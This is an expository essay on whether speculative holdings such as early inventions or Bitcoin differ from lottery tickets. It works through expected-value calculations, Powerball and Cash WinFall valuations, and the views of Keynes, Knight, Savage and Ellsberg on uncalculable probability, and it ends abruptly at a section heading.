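# Speculative holdings and lottery tickets: does a calculable minimum expected value tell them apart?

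## What is being compared?

A speculative holding is an asset whose worth depends mainly on whether it becomes useful or wanted later. Examples include a share in an early-stage company, a patent on an untried device and a newly launched currency. Critics often liken such assets to lottery tickets. Owners often reply that they hold an option on future usefulness, and that such an option differs from a lottery ticket. The strength of this reply depends on what the difference is and whether it gives anyone a reason to buy speculative holdings but refuse lottery tickets.

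### Two purchases at $2

Two buyers each have $2. One buys a lottery ticket, which is a claim to a prize that a lottery awards by chance on a set date, at published odds. The holder has nothing to decide before the draw. This ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million on Saturday.

The other buyer puts $2 into an invention, such as a new kind of valve. The stake pays $200 if a manufacturer finds a use for the valve and nothing otherwise. There are no published odds, but people who know the trade put the chance between 0.5% and 3% and cannot narrow it further. Both purchases are long shots, meaning bets that probably lose the stake but pay many times as much if they succeed.

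The expected value of a purchase is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, before subtracting the price. The ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of paying $1 million, so its expected value is $1. A buyer who pays $2 for it loses $1 on average.

The same calculation gives no single answer for the valve, because its probability is a range. The minimum expected value is the lowest expected value over all the probabilities that the evidence leaves open, here 0.5% of $200, or $1. The maximum expected value is the highest, 3% of $200, or $6. (Decision theorists also call these the lower and upper expectation.) The minimum is still an average, not the worst outcome, which is $0 for both buyers. The ticket's minimum and maximum are both $1, because the published odds leave only one probability open. The two purchases therefore have the same minimum expected value, and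 a buyer who looked only at that could not tell them apart.

The break-even probability, the chance of success at which expected value equals price, is the price divided by the payoff. For the valve it is 1%, which lies inside the range, so the evidence does not show whether the stake is worth $2.

An option is a right, without an obligation, to do something later, such as buy, develop, sell or abandon. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, a guide from the US securities regulator, gives the example of a contract that costs $2.20 a share and lets its owner buy a stock at $70 until a date in December. Suppose the stock can end only at $80 or $65, with equal chances. The right to buy at $70 then pays $10 or nothing, an average of $5. A binding promise to buy at $70 would gain $10 or lose $5, an average of $2.50, so the freedom to decline adds $2.50 on average.

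The stock option differs from the lottery ticket because its owner has a decision to make. People sometimes say that an option differs from a gamble because the loss is limited, but the buyer of a lottery ticket also loses at most the price. By the standard of having a decision, the valve stake is not yet an option, since its owner waits just as the ticket holder does. It would become one if it carried, for example, a right to invest more after the first factory trial. Patents often give their owners a choice of this sort. Pakes (1984), in *Patents as Options*, estimated what European patents were worth to their owners from their repeated decisions whether to pay the renewal fee or let the patent lapse.

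### Lottery ticket or option: the case of Bitcoin

Economists have seriously described real assets as lottery tickets. Kenneth Rogoff (2018), a Harvard professor and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, called cryptocurrency coins "lottery tickets that pay off in a dystopian future" in *Betting on Dystopia*. In that future, the coins are used by rogue and failed states, or by people who have lost all privacy. Bitcoin had fallen from $20,000 to about $4,000 in the year before the column appeared. An article from the World Economic Forum (2018) similarly described cryptocurrencies as investments more like stamps or lottery tickets than like government money, stocks or bonds.

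Rogoff's column rates a long-term value of $100 as likelier than one of $100,000, but adds that this does not make the coins worthless. If these were the only two outcomes, and ignoring interest, a price of $4,000 would equal the expected value at a 3.9% chance of $100,000, even though $100 would be almost 25 times as likely. The claim that a coin, or anything else, will probably be worthless is therefore a poor argument against buying it.

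Bitcoin later reached about $113,000. In August 2025 Rogoff conceded that his forecast had missed badly and said he had expected stricter American regulation, according to The Defiant's *Harvard's Rogoff Concedes 2018 Bitcoin Call Miss as Price Tops $113,000*. *Bitcoin's Four-Year Cycle* (Belov, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 the price was 53% below its record. Neither the later prices nor Rogoff's concession settles whether bitcoin was a lottery ticket in 2018, because lottery tickets sometimes win, and one good result is weak evidence that the chance had been better than 3.9%.

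The opposite label also has serious support. *The Option Value of Money* (Isch-Taudien and Monnet, 2026) models an economy in which sellers always take cash but must pay an adoption cost before they can take cryptocurrency. In the simplest version, a random public signal arrives at most once. Before the signal, nobody pays with the coin, but buyers hold it at a positive price because they expect it to gain value when sellers adopt it. This happens only if the adoption cost is neither so high that sellers never adopt nor so low that they adopt at once. In a fuller version, the trigger is a government that turns "rogue" and inflates the currency for its own benefit. Fitted to the US economy and Bitcoin's price, that version gives a yearly chance of adoption between 0.20% and 2.96%.

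That is close to Rogoff's picture. Both works describe an asset with no ordinary use today that pays off, with a small probability, if governments behave badly. One calls it a lottery ticket and the other an option, but the choice of noun seems to matter very little here. Anyone who thinks it does matter has to point to a feature of the asset that a lottery ticket lacks.

### Calculability, timing and the shape of the payoff

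Owners of speculative holdings have pointed to three such features.

The most common distinction is calculability. Anyone can work out a lottery ticket's expected value from the published odds, but a new currency or an untried device may have no odds to use. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Should You Buy Bitcoin?* argues that within a year the price could double, rise tenfold or fall by 95%, and that economic analysis cannot help to predict which. The economist John Maynard Keynes held more generally that some prospects have no calculable probability. Isch-Taudien and Monnet did derive chances of adoption, but the highest is almost fifteen times the lowest. These chances also come from the market price, so a buyer cannot use them to check whether that price is fair.

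It is odd to defend buying a holding on the grounds that nobody can calculate its expected value. Not knowing what something is worth normally counts against it, and an expected value that can't be calculated isn't necessarily high. A better defence is that the evidence, though vague, supports a minimum expected value above the price. The valve stake fails that condition at $2 but would meet it at 80 cents.

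When discussing timing, people tend to confuse when the value becomes known with what the holder can do before then. The ticket's value becomes known in one moment on Saturday, while the valve's emerges over years, through trials, orders and rival designs. But a set date is not enough to make something a lottery ticket, because the stock option in the SEC's example also has a fixed last day. Lacking a set date does not make something an option either. In the cryptocurrency model, the signal comes at an unknown time, and a holder can do nothing to make it come sooner.

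The best-known denial that start-ups are lottery tickets rests on what people can do before the outcome. It appears in *Peter Thiel's CS183*, Blake Masters's notes on a 2012 class by the investor Peter Thiel, under the heading "You Are Not A Lottery Ticket". Thiel argues that skill matters more than people admit and that founders can plan for a knowable future. His evidence is a list of people who built several very valuable companies, and he grants that there is no airtight argument, since nobody can start Facebook 1,000 times under identical conditions and count the successes. He may be right about founders, but his case applies poorly to someone with a $2 stake and no say in the company, for whom the founder's skill is another factor in its chance of success. It also doesn't help an owner who calls the stake an "option", because Thiel disapproves of chasing "optionality", which he treats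 as a habit of people who believe the future is unknowable.

The remaining possible difference is the shape of the payoff. A lottery has a stated prize, whereas a successful invention or currency may have a payoff with no fixed upper limit. (The $200 for the valve is a simplification to keep the sums short.) The essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb uses "lottery-ticket fallacy" for the mistake of treating the two as alike. Lottery tickets also bring many small losses and a rare large gain, so the claim has to be about the missing upper limit.

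### The view that only the price matters

Some writers would set all three features aside because they think a purchase is worth its expected value, which the buyer need only compare with the price. The horse-racing writer Steven Crist applies this view to betting in the chapter *Crist on Value* (dated to 2001 by FinMasters and excerpted by Hedge Fund Alpha). He tells readers to look for a horse whose odds pay more than its true chances warrant, rather than the horse they like or the one most likely to win.

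VoxEU's *Cryptocurrencies are lousy investments* applied the same rule to a speculative holding. Its rough calculation puts a very long-term investor's return between nothing and 100 times the money invested. A risk-neutral investor, who cares only about expected value, should then hold cryptocurrencies if the chance that they entirely replace M1 (roughly, cash and money in current accounts) is above 1%. The valve has the same threshold because it also pays 100 times its price.

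Cold Takes' *Expected Value*, an introductory blog post, uses a scratch ticket to give the standard argument that a thing's value is just its expected value. The ticket has a 15% chance of paying $1, a 4.9999% chance of $10 and a 0.0001% chance of $100,000, so its expected value is about $0.75 (the post mistakenly gives $0.85). Over a billion independent tickets, the average winnings would be very close to that amount, so on this argument each ticket is worth as much as $0.75 in cash.

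The answer is weaker for someone who scratches a thousand tickets. That person has a 99.9% chance of not winning the $100,000 prize, and without it the average is $0.65 per ticket. The post's reply is that people make many different bets over a lifetime, and these average out together. That is fair for ordinary bets, but less so when one very rare prize makes up much of the total.

A more basic difficulty is that the rule compares the price with a single number, but the valve's buyer has a range. A price of $2 lies between the minimum of $1 and the maximum of $6, so the comparison is inconclusive until someone narrows the range or adds a rule for choosing within it. Believers in expected value usually narrow it to a best guess, but much of the dispute is about whether the buyer is entitled to one.

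### Kind, purchase and stake

Much of the argument over options and lottery tickets goes wrong because it treats separate questions as one:

- Do the two differ in kind?
- Which is the better purchase at its price?
- How much of one's money should go into it?

Abrams and Garibaldi (2010), in *Finding good bets in the lottery, and why you shouldn't take them*, describe two drawings whose expected returns had opposite signs. In March 2007 the Mega Millions lottery advertised a jackpot of $390 million, and a ticket had an expected return of −26%. A month later Lotto Texas advertised only $75 million, and the expected return was +30%. Both were lottery tickets, with published odds, a set date and nothing for the holder to decide, so a buyer can't tell whether to refuse something just from knowing that it is a lottery ticket. The Texas ticket was still a poor investment. Its risk was so large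 that a well-chosen portfolio would have held a negligible share of such tickets, which is why Abrams and Garibaldi distinguish a "good bet" from a "good investment".

The valve's owner may therefore be right to say "this is not a lottery ticket" and still have overpaid, or may have paid a fair price but invested far too much money.

### Changing one feature at a time

An invention differs from a lottery ticket in many ways, so comparing the two directly cannot show which difference matters. A cleaner method is to start with the $2 ticket, change only one feature, and see whether the decision to buy it changes. The buyer in this test wants money, not entertainment, and would not miss $2, so risk aversion does not affect the choice.

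| Feature changed | The altered ticket |
|---|---|
| Price | It costs 50 cents |
| Calculability | The lottery publishes only a range of odds, from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 400,000 |
| Date of the draw | The draw comes at some unannounced time in the next ten years |
| Decisions before the draw | After half the numbers are out, the holder may return the ticket for part of its price |
| Shape of the payoff | The prize has no stated upper limit |

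The change of price is a benchmark, and its result is clear. A ticket with an expected value of $1 is a bad buy at $2 and a good one at 50 cents, though it is the same kind of thing at either price. People who think only price and expected value matter predict that the other changes will alter the verdict only if they alter the expected value.

A right to return the ticket raises its expected value, so a buyer might accept the altered ticket for that reason alone. Testing that prediction therefore requires shrinking the prize until the expected value is back at $1. If the buyer then refuses again, the right to return mattered only because it raised the expected value. If the buyer still accepts, having a decision to make matters in itself.

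A test of calculability cannot hold the expected value at $1. Once the lottery withholds the exact odds, there is no single expected value, only a minimum of 25 cents and a maximum of $2.50. The test can keep the same machine for drawing the numbers and change only what the buyer knows about it.

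## How well is the value of a lottery ticket known?

The one-in-a-million ticket was easy to value because its winner would receive exactly $1 million. Tickets for the big American jackpots are harder to value because the lottery pays the advertised sum over decades, the government taxes it, and several winners may have to share it. A buyer has to allow for all of this before comparing the ticket's value with its price.

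### A Powerball ticket in November 2026

Powerball is sold in 45 US states and the United Kingdom. A ticket costs $2 in the US, according to JC Post's *Powerball drawing for 10th largest prize in game history* (2026). The player picks five white balls from 69 and one red ball from 26, and wins the jackpot by matching all six. There are 292,201,338 possible combinations. A single ticket from New Jersey won an advertised $847 million on November 4, 2026, according to JC Post's *One winner claims 9th largest Powerball jackpot in game history* (2026).

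The advertised jackpot of $847 million is the total of 30 payments over 29 years. Dividing it by the number of combinations gives $2.90, more than the price of a ticket, but this overstates the ticket's value because money that arrives decades later is worth less today. The better measure is the cash sum, $363.1 million, which a winner can take at once. It is 43% of the advertised figure, and Abrams and Garibaldi treat it as essentially equal to the present value of the instalments. The ratio of cash value to advertised jackpot also changes from year to year. Fortune (2025) reported cash values of $735.3 million for an advertised $1.6 billion in December 2025 (46%) and $997.6 million for $2.04 billion in 2022 (49%).

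Scientific American's *Is the Lottery Ever a Good Bet?* gives the top federal tax rate as 37%, which would leave about $229 million. State taxes vary, and some states charge none, so the calculations here ignore them.

Powerball also has eight smaller prizes, and the Pennsylvania Lottery publishes the odds of each. The $1 million prize adds 8.6 cents to the value of a ticket, the $50,000 prize adds 5.5 cents, and the two $4 prizes together add 14.8 cents. All eight together add about 32 cents before tax.

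| Step | Value per $2 ticket |
|---|---|
| Advertised jackpot, $847 million | $2.90 |
| Cash jackpot, $363.1 million | $1.24 |
| Cash jackpot after 37% federal tax | $0.78 |
| The same, allowing for the chance of sharing | $0.75 |
| With the smaller prizes added | $1.07 |

The buyer therefore lost about 93 cents per ticket on average. The fourth line is the only one that needs more than division, and the only one that nobody could have calculated exactly before the draw.

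### The chance of sharing

Let λ be the expected number of other winners. If everybody picks numbers at random, λ is the number of other tickets divided by the number of combinations. The fraction of the jackpot that a winner keeps, on average, is then

(1 − e^(−λ))/λ

where e is about 2.718.

The formula comes from dividing the average payout by the average number of winners. The chance that at least one ticket wins is 1 − e^(−λ), so the lottery pays out that fraction of the jackpot on average, and the average number of winners is λ. (With millions of tickets, it makes no practical difference whether λ includes one's own.) At λ = 1, the lottery has a 63% chance of paying the jackpot and the average number of winners is one, so a winner keeps about 63% of the jackpot on average.

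The number of smaller winners in the November drawing gives a rough estimate of sales. Twenty-nine tickets matched four white balls and the red one, at odds of 1 in 913,129, which suggests that players bought about 26 million tickets. That estimate could easily be off by several million, but another 10 million tickets would have lowered the value of each by only about a cent.

| Drawing | Tickets in play | λ | Average share a winner keeps |
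|---|---|---|---|
| November 4, 2026 | about 26 million | 0.09 | 96% |
| October 2, 2023 | about 65 million | 0.22 | 90% |
| Illustration | 292 million | 1 | 63% |
| January 13, 2016 | 635 million | 2.17 | 41% |

The 2023 row uses a report by Fortune (2023) that players had covered just over 20% of the combinations. The 2016 figure comes from Scientific American, which puts the chance of more than one winner in that drawing above 60%, and three tickets won.

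Players do not pick at random, so a prize can be split among many more tickets than random choice would produce. Brown and Ziemba (2022), in *Lotto as Options*, describe a Canadian drawing in March 2008 that produced 23, 40, 41, 42, 44 and 45, with 43 as the bonus number. If players had chosen at random, about three tickets would have won one of the prizes, but 239 shared it. A buyer who avoids birthdays and neat rows on the form has the same chance of winning as anyone else but can expect to keep more of the prize.

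### Exact odds and uncertain sales

The odds of winning the jackpot are 1 in 292,201,338 however many people play, but a ticket's expected value depends on sales, which rise with the jackpot.

Kim and Skiena (2020), in *Maximizing the Expected Value of a Lottery Ticket*, fitted a curve to past Powerball sales, which grew roughly with the square of the advertised jackpot. On their figures, a ticket's value peaked at a jackpot of about $1.02 billion, where their formula gives about one other winner, and then fell as sharing outweighed the larger prize. They found that tickets were worth more than $2 for jackpots between $775 million and $1.67 billion. But they used advertised jackpots, with no deduction for tax or for payment over 29 years, and left out the smaller prizes. Their peak value of about $2.20 would fall to about 59 cents with November's cash ratio and federal tax, or to 91 cents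 if the smaller prizes were also counted.

The curve also no longer fits ticket sales well. For an $847 million jackpot, it predicts sales of about 206 million tickets, roughly eight times the number estimated from the November winners. Scientific American notes that the buying manias have subsided since 2016.

In November the error in predicted sales would hardly have mattered, because the ticket was worth 88 cents at the predicted sales and $1.07 at the likely ones, both far below $2. It mattered a great deal for the record $2.04 billion jackpot of November 2022. Counting the smaller prizes, that ticket was worth about $2.47 if nobody else won, and more than $2 if players bought fewer than about 150 million tickets. Kim and Skiena's curve, extrapolated to that jackpot, predicts sales of more than a billion tickets, which would make each ticket worth about 85 cents.

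Scientific American reports that sales were low enough to make the ticket worth more than its price. A buyer could not have been sure of this beforehand, because the lottery does not publish sales before a drawing. The $2 price lay between the possible values of 85 cents and $2.47, so the buyer was in much the same position as the buyer of the valve stake, whose expected value was somewhere between $1 and $6. The lottery buyer knew the exact odds of matching the numbers but had to guess how many other people would play.

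### Tickets worth more than their price

The 2022 drawing was modestly favourable, but this was clear only in hindsight. Some buyers have found better tickets in advance and bought them in bulk.

Massachusetts ran a game called Cash WinFall from 2004 until January 2012. For $2, a player chose six numbers from 46. If the jackpot reached $2 million and nobody won it, the lottery "rolled down" the money into the smaller prizes. In his slides *How to Win the Lottery*, the MIT mathematician Roe (2024) puts the value of the smaller prizes at 69 cents a ticket in an ordinary drawing. In a roll-down, the prize for matching four numbers rose from $150 to about $808, and a ticket was worth $2.43. If somebody won the jackpot, however, the smaller prizes were still worth only 69 cents a ticket. Roe puts the chance of this at about 1 in 7.5 when players buy 1.25 million tickets. Allowing for this and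 for the buyer's own chance at the jackpot, he values the ticket at $2.46, or 23% more than it cost.

In early 2005, James Harvey, an MIT student looking for a project, worked out within a few days that the game could be profitable. The Tech's *Inspector General’s Report on ‘MIT Group’* (2012) reports that about 50 people then put in $20 each and turned $1,000 into roughly $3,000. Over the next seven years the group bet between $17 million and $18 million. The state's Inspector General estimated its profit at $3.5 million or more before tax, assuming a 20% return because Harvey would not disclose the real one. The estimate doesn't account for the labour of members, who filled in betting slips by hand, or of Harvey, who worked on the game nearly full time.

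The group usually aimed to buy about 300,000 tickets for each roll-down. By Roe's odds, about 375 of those tickets would match four numbers, so luck largely evened out within a single drawing. Luck doesn't even out this way in Powerball, because much of a ticket's value comes from one prize that almost nobody wins.

The group also found a way to choose when a favorable drawing would happen. In August 2010 it caused a roll-down on its own by buying 700,000 tickets, enough to push the jackpot to $2 million. Roe puts its profit at $700,000 on $1.4 million of tickets.

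In 1992, Virginia's state lottery had 7,059,052 combinations at $1 each and a jackpot of $27 million, so a ticket's share of the advertised jackpot was $3.82. A ticket would still have been worth its price if tax, payment by instalments and sharing with other winners had removed nearly three quarters of that. Stefan Mandel, a Romanian-born gambler living in Melbourne, and his investors therefore set out to buy every combination. Shean and Winston (1992), in *Australian Lotto Link Revealed*, reported that the group had wired $7.2 million to a Virginia bank.

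The buyers ran out of time before buying every combination. *Time* reported that they had spent about $5 million, which would have given them roughly a 71% chance of holding the winning combination. According to the mathematicians Polster and Ross (2011), in *Winning the Lotto by the Melbourne Method*, they were the only ones who held it. Polster and Ross add that the method is a gamble even with a huge jackpot, because a buyer of every combination is certain to win but may have to share the prize.

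*Does it Pay to Buy the Pot in the Canadian 6/49 Lotto?* (Moffitt and Ziemba, 2018) shows that a syndicate holding one ticket for every combination earns more than its proportional share of the jackpot, because its tickets don't duplicate one another as the crowd's do. If the crowd buys as many tickets as there are combinations, the syndicate owns half of all the tickets but collects 63% of the jackpot on average.

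In April 2023 another group bought nearly all of the 25.8 million combinations in Lotto Texas, at $1 each. It won an advertised jackpot of $95 million, worth $57.8 million in cash. Even half of that would have covered the tickets before tax. The political reaction came in 2025, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Texas Rangers to investigate and the legislature abolished the Texas Lottery Commission and gave its work to another state agency.

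The Texas purchase also shows that the published odds were a poor guide to what a ticket was worth to anyone outside the group. Dividing the cash jackpot by the number of combinations gives $2.24 a ticket. The purchase did not change the odds of winning, but an outsider who picked the right numbers would almost certainly have had to share the jackpot with the group, so the ticket was worth at most about $1.12.

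### The argument from the seller's terms

Many people would say that a buyer doesn't need this arithmetic, because the lottery sets the odds, prizes and price to make money. It must pay out less than it takes in, so the buyer must lose on average. If this argument worked for every ticket, it would also cast doubt on many speculative holdings, since a founder selling shares or the issuer of a new coin also sets terms to make a profit.

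The argument is a good guide for anyone who buys without checking. Brown and Ziemba estimate that the prize pool in most lotto games is about half of sales. Scientific American calculates that a $20 million Powerball jackpot adds only about 7 cents to the value of a $2 ticket. Abrams and Garibaldi accept the argument for simple games, in which each drawing's ticket sales cover its prizes.

When money rolls over from one drawing to the next, a lottery can sell some tickets for less than they are worth and still come out ahead over the whole series. Massachusetts kept 40% of the price of every Cash WinFall ticket, including the ones worth $2.46. The syndicates' profits came from people who had bought tickets in earlier weeks and built up the jackpot without winning it. In its *Comment on Report by Office of the Inspector General*, the Massachusetts Office of the State Treasurer accepted the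 findings that the game had worked as intended and had made money for the lottery. Officials had known about the syndicates for years and had waived betting limits for them.

A lottery may also give value away on purpose. In 1992 the Irish National Lottery guaranteed £100 for matching four numbers, a prize that was usually around £10, and paid for the offer with unclaimed prize money. The lottery's then director later recalled in Public Gaming that the jackpot had also rolled over, and that a group of gamblers set out to buy every combination of numbers.

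A better version of the argument relies on the other buyers. When a jackpot grows large enough to be attractive, so many people buy tickets that the chance of having to share the prize removes the advantage. Abrams and Garibaldi used this reasoning in 2010 to predict that Powerball and Mega Millions would probably never offer a ticket worth more than its price. Whenever either jackpot had become large enough to matter, the number of $1 tickets sold had exceeded the after-tax cash jackpot in dollars. The prediction was reasonable given that record, but it depended on how people would behave, and by 2022 the number of buyers had fallen enough to make it wrong.

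Sellers can also close a favourable game. Massachusetts tightened its limits on bulk sales and then ended Cash WinFall, though only after the *Boston Globe* exposed the syndicates. Such actions make good tickets rare and often short-lived, but they do not lower the tickets' value while they are on sale. A $2 Cash WinFall ticket was worth about 69 cents, plus a small chance at the jackpot, in an ordinary week and $2.46 in a roll-down.

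## Can the expected value of a speculative holding be calculated?

Unlike a Powerball buyer, someone who pays $2 for a stake in the valve does not know the exact odds of a payoff, and many economists have doubted that such a stake has exact odds.

### Keynes and Knight on missing odds

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, treated roulette and "the prospect of a Victory bond being drawn" as calculable. (Victory bonds were British government bonds from just after the First World War, some of which the government chose by lot each year for repayment.) He wrote that for other prospects, including the price of copper in twenty years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". He called life expectancy slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so.

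Keynes thought that people invest despite this. They have to decide, so they behave as if they had added up the possible gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability. In practice, he thought, they copy one another, accept existing prices as a correct summary of future prospects, and assume that present conditions will continue. Because these habits rest on so little evidence, he expected valuations to change suddenly and violently.

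The American economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, explained why some odds can't be measured. Anyone can calculate the chance of throwing a six with a perfect die without throwing it. The chance of a house fire can't be calculated that way, but an insurer can measure it by counting past fires in similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method, because the decision is too unusual to belong to a large group of similar cases. The manufacturer can only make an estimate and form some sense of how far to trust it. Knight called measurable cases like dice and fires "risk" and cases like the factory "uncertainty".

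This distinction matters in business because a firm can treat a measurable risk as a cost. Some of a champagne maker's bottles always burst, but the proportion is nearly constant, so the maker can include the loss in the price, just as it includes the cost of labour.

The valve falls between the house fire and the factory. Knight accepted that nothing is completely unique, and said one could find comparable cases by counting how often similar ventures had succeeded or how often the person making the estimate had been right before. Either count might narrow the range of 0.5% to 3%, though someone would still have to judge which earlier inventions were similar enough to include. Counting helps less with a new kind of currency, which has far fewer precedents.

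### Probabilities inferred from bets

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage held the opposing view that a probability measures how strongly a person believes something. The person's choices between bets reveal that strength, so no group of similar cases is needed. The decision theorist Ellsberg illustrated this in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) with Ramsey's remark that a probability of 1/3 goes with the kind of belief that would lead to a bet at 2 to 1.

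The same method works for the valve. Suppose a buyer can choose between a bet that pays $200 if a manufacturer finds a use for the valve and a bet that pays $200 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 1,000 balls. If she prefers the valve bet when 10 balls are red and the bag bet when 20 are red, her probability that a manufacturer will find a use for the valve is between 1% and 2%. If she is indifferent when 15 are red, her probability is 1.5%, and the stake has an expected value of $3 for her.

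Savage showed in 1954 that this works for every event if a person's choices obey certain rules. For example, someone who prefers one bet to a second, and the second to a third, must prefer the first to the third. Under another rule, the sure-thing principle, a choice between two bets must not depend on what they pay in cases where both pay the same.

Ramsey and de Finetti also argued for keeping one's bets consistent, because an opponent can otherwise arrange a certain loss. A person who pays 60 cents for a promise of $1 if the valve succeeds, and another 60 cents for a promise of $1 if it fails, has spent $1.20 to receive $1.

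If this view is right, anyone willing to choose between bets can calculate the expected value of anything. But two buyers can both be perfectly consistent when one settles on a probability of 0.5% and the other on 3%, which makes the stake worth $1 to the first and $6 to the second. The method gives each buyer a number to act on but doesn't ensure that the number is accurate.

### Ellsberg's urn

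Ellsberg argued that in some situations many reasonable people don't follow Savage's rules and, after thinking about it, don't want to. His best-known example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and each of the following bets pays $100 if it wins.

| Bet | Winning colours | Chance of winning | Expected value |
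|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| B | Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 to $66.67 |
| C | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33.33 to $100 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 |

Asked to choose between A and B, and then between C and D, people most often pick A and D, the two bets with known chances. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring A to B implies that red is more probable than black:

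P(red) > P(black)

Preferring D to C implies that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides makes black more probable than red. It doesn't help to suppose that the person values $100 in some unusual way, because all four bets have the same prize. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, since C and D are simply A and B with a $100 prize for yellow added to each.

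Ellsberg based this on informal questioning, much of it of other decision theorists. The economist Paul Samuelson followed the rules. Several others, including Savage himself, broke them and stood by their choices after thinking it over. Laboratory experiments later found the same pattern repeatedly.

Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, argued that people should correct such choices. Suppose that a coin toss decides which bet a person gets. Under one plan, heads gives A and tails gives D. Under the other, heads gives B and tails gives C. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C should prefer the first plan, because it gives them the bet they prefer however the coin lands. Yet both plans win exactly half the time, whatever colour the ball is. Ellsberg answered that the coin changes the problem, and it does, because it removes the effect of the unknown proportion. But Raiffa's argument makes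 the usual choices less obviously sensible. Decision theorists still disagree about this.

Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for situations in which information about the odds is scarce, unreliable or conflicting, and he expected to find it in the results of research and development. Some buyers of the valve stake may therefore have no single probability for its success, even in Ramsey's sense. Several rules for choosing when the odds are unknown use a minimum expected value. Ellsberg's evidence doesn't support owners who present the lack of odds as an attraction, since most people preferred the bets with known chances.

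### Four meanings of "calculable"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "calculable", which can refer to at least four sources of a probability.

| Source | $2 lottery ticket | Valve stake | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chances | 1 in a million | None | None |
| An agreed model | The rules of the draw | Counts of similar inventions, if people accept them as similar | None; economists use rival models |
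| One person's credence (degree of belief) | 1 in a million, for anyone who trusts the lottery | Whatever the buyer would bet on, such as 1.5% | Whatever the buyer would bet on |
| Market price | 1 in 500,000 | 1% | 0.20% to 2.96% a year, on one model |

When Keynes denied that a new invention has a calculable probability, he meant that it has no known chances and no model with a scientific basis. Ramsey could accept this and still say that every buyer has some degree of belief that the invention will succeed. An owner who says that nobody can calculate a holding's expected value and a critic who says that anyone can may therefore both be right, if the owner means a calculation from known chances and the critic means one from a buyer's own degrees of belief.

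Bitcoin has no agreed valuation model. The Bank of Canada paper *On the Value of Virtual Currencies* (2016) divides a virtual currency's exchange rate into a purely speculative part and a part that depends on the payments people currently make with it. Isch-Taudien and Monnet model Bitcoin as an option on future use and leave out current payments. Even if everyone accepted their model, it wouldn't settle the coin's value. The main version always has a second solution, no matter how much merchants must pay to start accepting the coin, in which nobody ever adopts it and it is worth nothing. Which solution applies depends on what people expect one another to do.

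The row for market price gives the break-even probability, which equals the true chance only if the price is fair. For the lottery ticket, the break-even probability is 1 in 500,000, twice the true chance. The valve's price could be just as misleading, but nobody would notice because there are no published odds to compare with the 1%.

### Reading a probability off the price of Bitcoin

The simple version of Isch-Taudien and Monnet's model gives the value of a coin that nobody yet uses for payments:

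Z₀ = Z₁ · βρ / (γ − β(1 − ρ))

The symbols have these meanings:

- Z₀ is the total value of all the coins today, before adoption, in terms of the goods they would buy.
- Z₁ is their total value after adoption.
- β is the discount factor, the present value of $1 that arrives one period later.
- ρ is the chance, in each period, of the event that leads sellers to adopt the coin.
- γ is the growth factor of the coin supply, which is 1 if the supply is fixed and 1.02 if it grows by 2% a period.

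The formula follows from asking what a holder would pay today for next period's prospects. With a fixed supply, the coins will be worth Z₁ next period if the event occurs and Z₀ again if it doesn't. Today's value is the average of the two, discounted by one period:

Z₀ = β(ρZ₁ + (1 − ρ)Z₀)

Solving for Z₀ gives the formula with γ = 1. If the supply grows, each existing coin is a smaller share of the total, which lowers Z₀.

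If β = 0.96, γ = 1 and the chance of adoption is 1% each year, then Z₀/Z₁ = 0.0096/0.0496, so today's value is about 19% of the value after adoption. A coin that would be worth $100 after adoption is worth $19.35 now. As a check, the coin has a 1% chance of being worth $100 next year and a 99% chance of still being worth $19.35. The average is $20.16, and 96% of that is $19.35. Today's value is far more than 1% of $100 because the chance recurs every year, and the total chance of adoption reaches about 39% over 50 years.

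A buyer who knows both ρ and Z₁ can use the formula to calculate what the coin is worth. Nobody knows either for Bitcoin, so Isch-Taudien and Monnet infer ρ from the price. In the simple version, with the same β and a fixed supply, the inferred ρ depends heavily on what the coin would be worth after adoption. The implied chance of adoption each year is 4.2% if the coin would then be worth twice today's price, 0.46% if it would be worth ten times as much, and 0.04% if a hundred times.

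In the extended version, the event is the government turning rogue. Isch-Taudien and Monnet derive the value after adoption from Americans' demand for money, which they estimate from 1951 to 2008 data. They then choose ρ so that the value of about 20 million bitcoins has the right ratio to a US money supply of about $22 trillion. They do this for three Bitcoin prices and two assumptions about how far sellers' prices exceed their costs.

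| Bitcoin price | Yearly chance, 10% markup | Yearly chance, 60% markup |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| $100,000 | 0.64% | 1.04% |
| $200,000 | 1.48% | 2.96% |

The implied chance rises with the price. If Bitcoin doubled from $100,000 to $200,000 because it became fashionable, this method would more than double the implied chance of adoption, even though nothing about the government had changed. An investor who then treated the higher figure as a reason to buy would be trusting existing prices in the way Keynes described.

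The figures also depend on strong assumptions: that all of Bitcoin's value comes from its possible use as money, that a rogue government stays rogue for ever, and that every seller accepts Bitcoin once the government changes. Isch-Taudien and Monnet call the result "whatever residual makes the model fit Bitcoin's price" and don't present it as a serious estimate of the danger from governments. They list speculation, momentum and demand for a store of value among the influences that the model can't separate. The range of 0.20% to 2.96% is therefore a poor basis for a minimum expected value. Its lower end is what a price of $10,000 would imply under these assumptions, and the true chance could be lower.

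The simple formula also works for a prize drawn at a random date. A ticket with a 1% chance each year of paying $100 is also worth $19.35 at the same discount factor. A Victory bond would be almost exactly such a ticket if it paid no interest and had the same chance of repayment every year. The same formula therefore applies to the bond, which is Keynes's example of a calculable prospect, and to a currency that may never find a use. They differ in where ρ comes from. The bond's holder can find ρ by counting the bonds in the draw.

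Isch-Taudien and Monnet speak of "option value" by analogy with a stock option, but in their model the decision to adopt the coin belongs to the sellers of goods, not to the holder. (A holder can sell the coin to someone else, but that concerns what people can do before the outcome, not whether they can calculate its value.)

### A ticket with sealed odds

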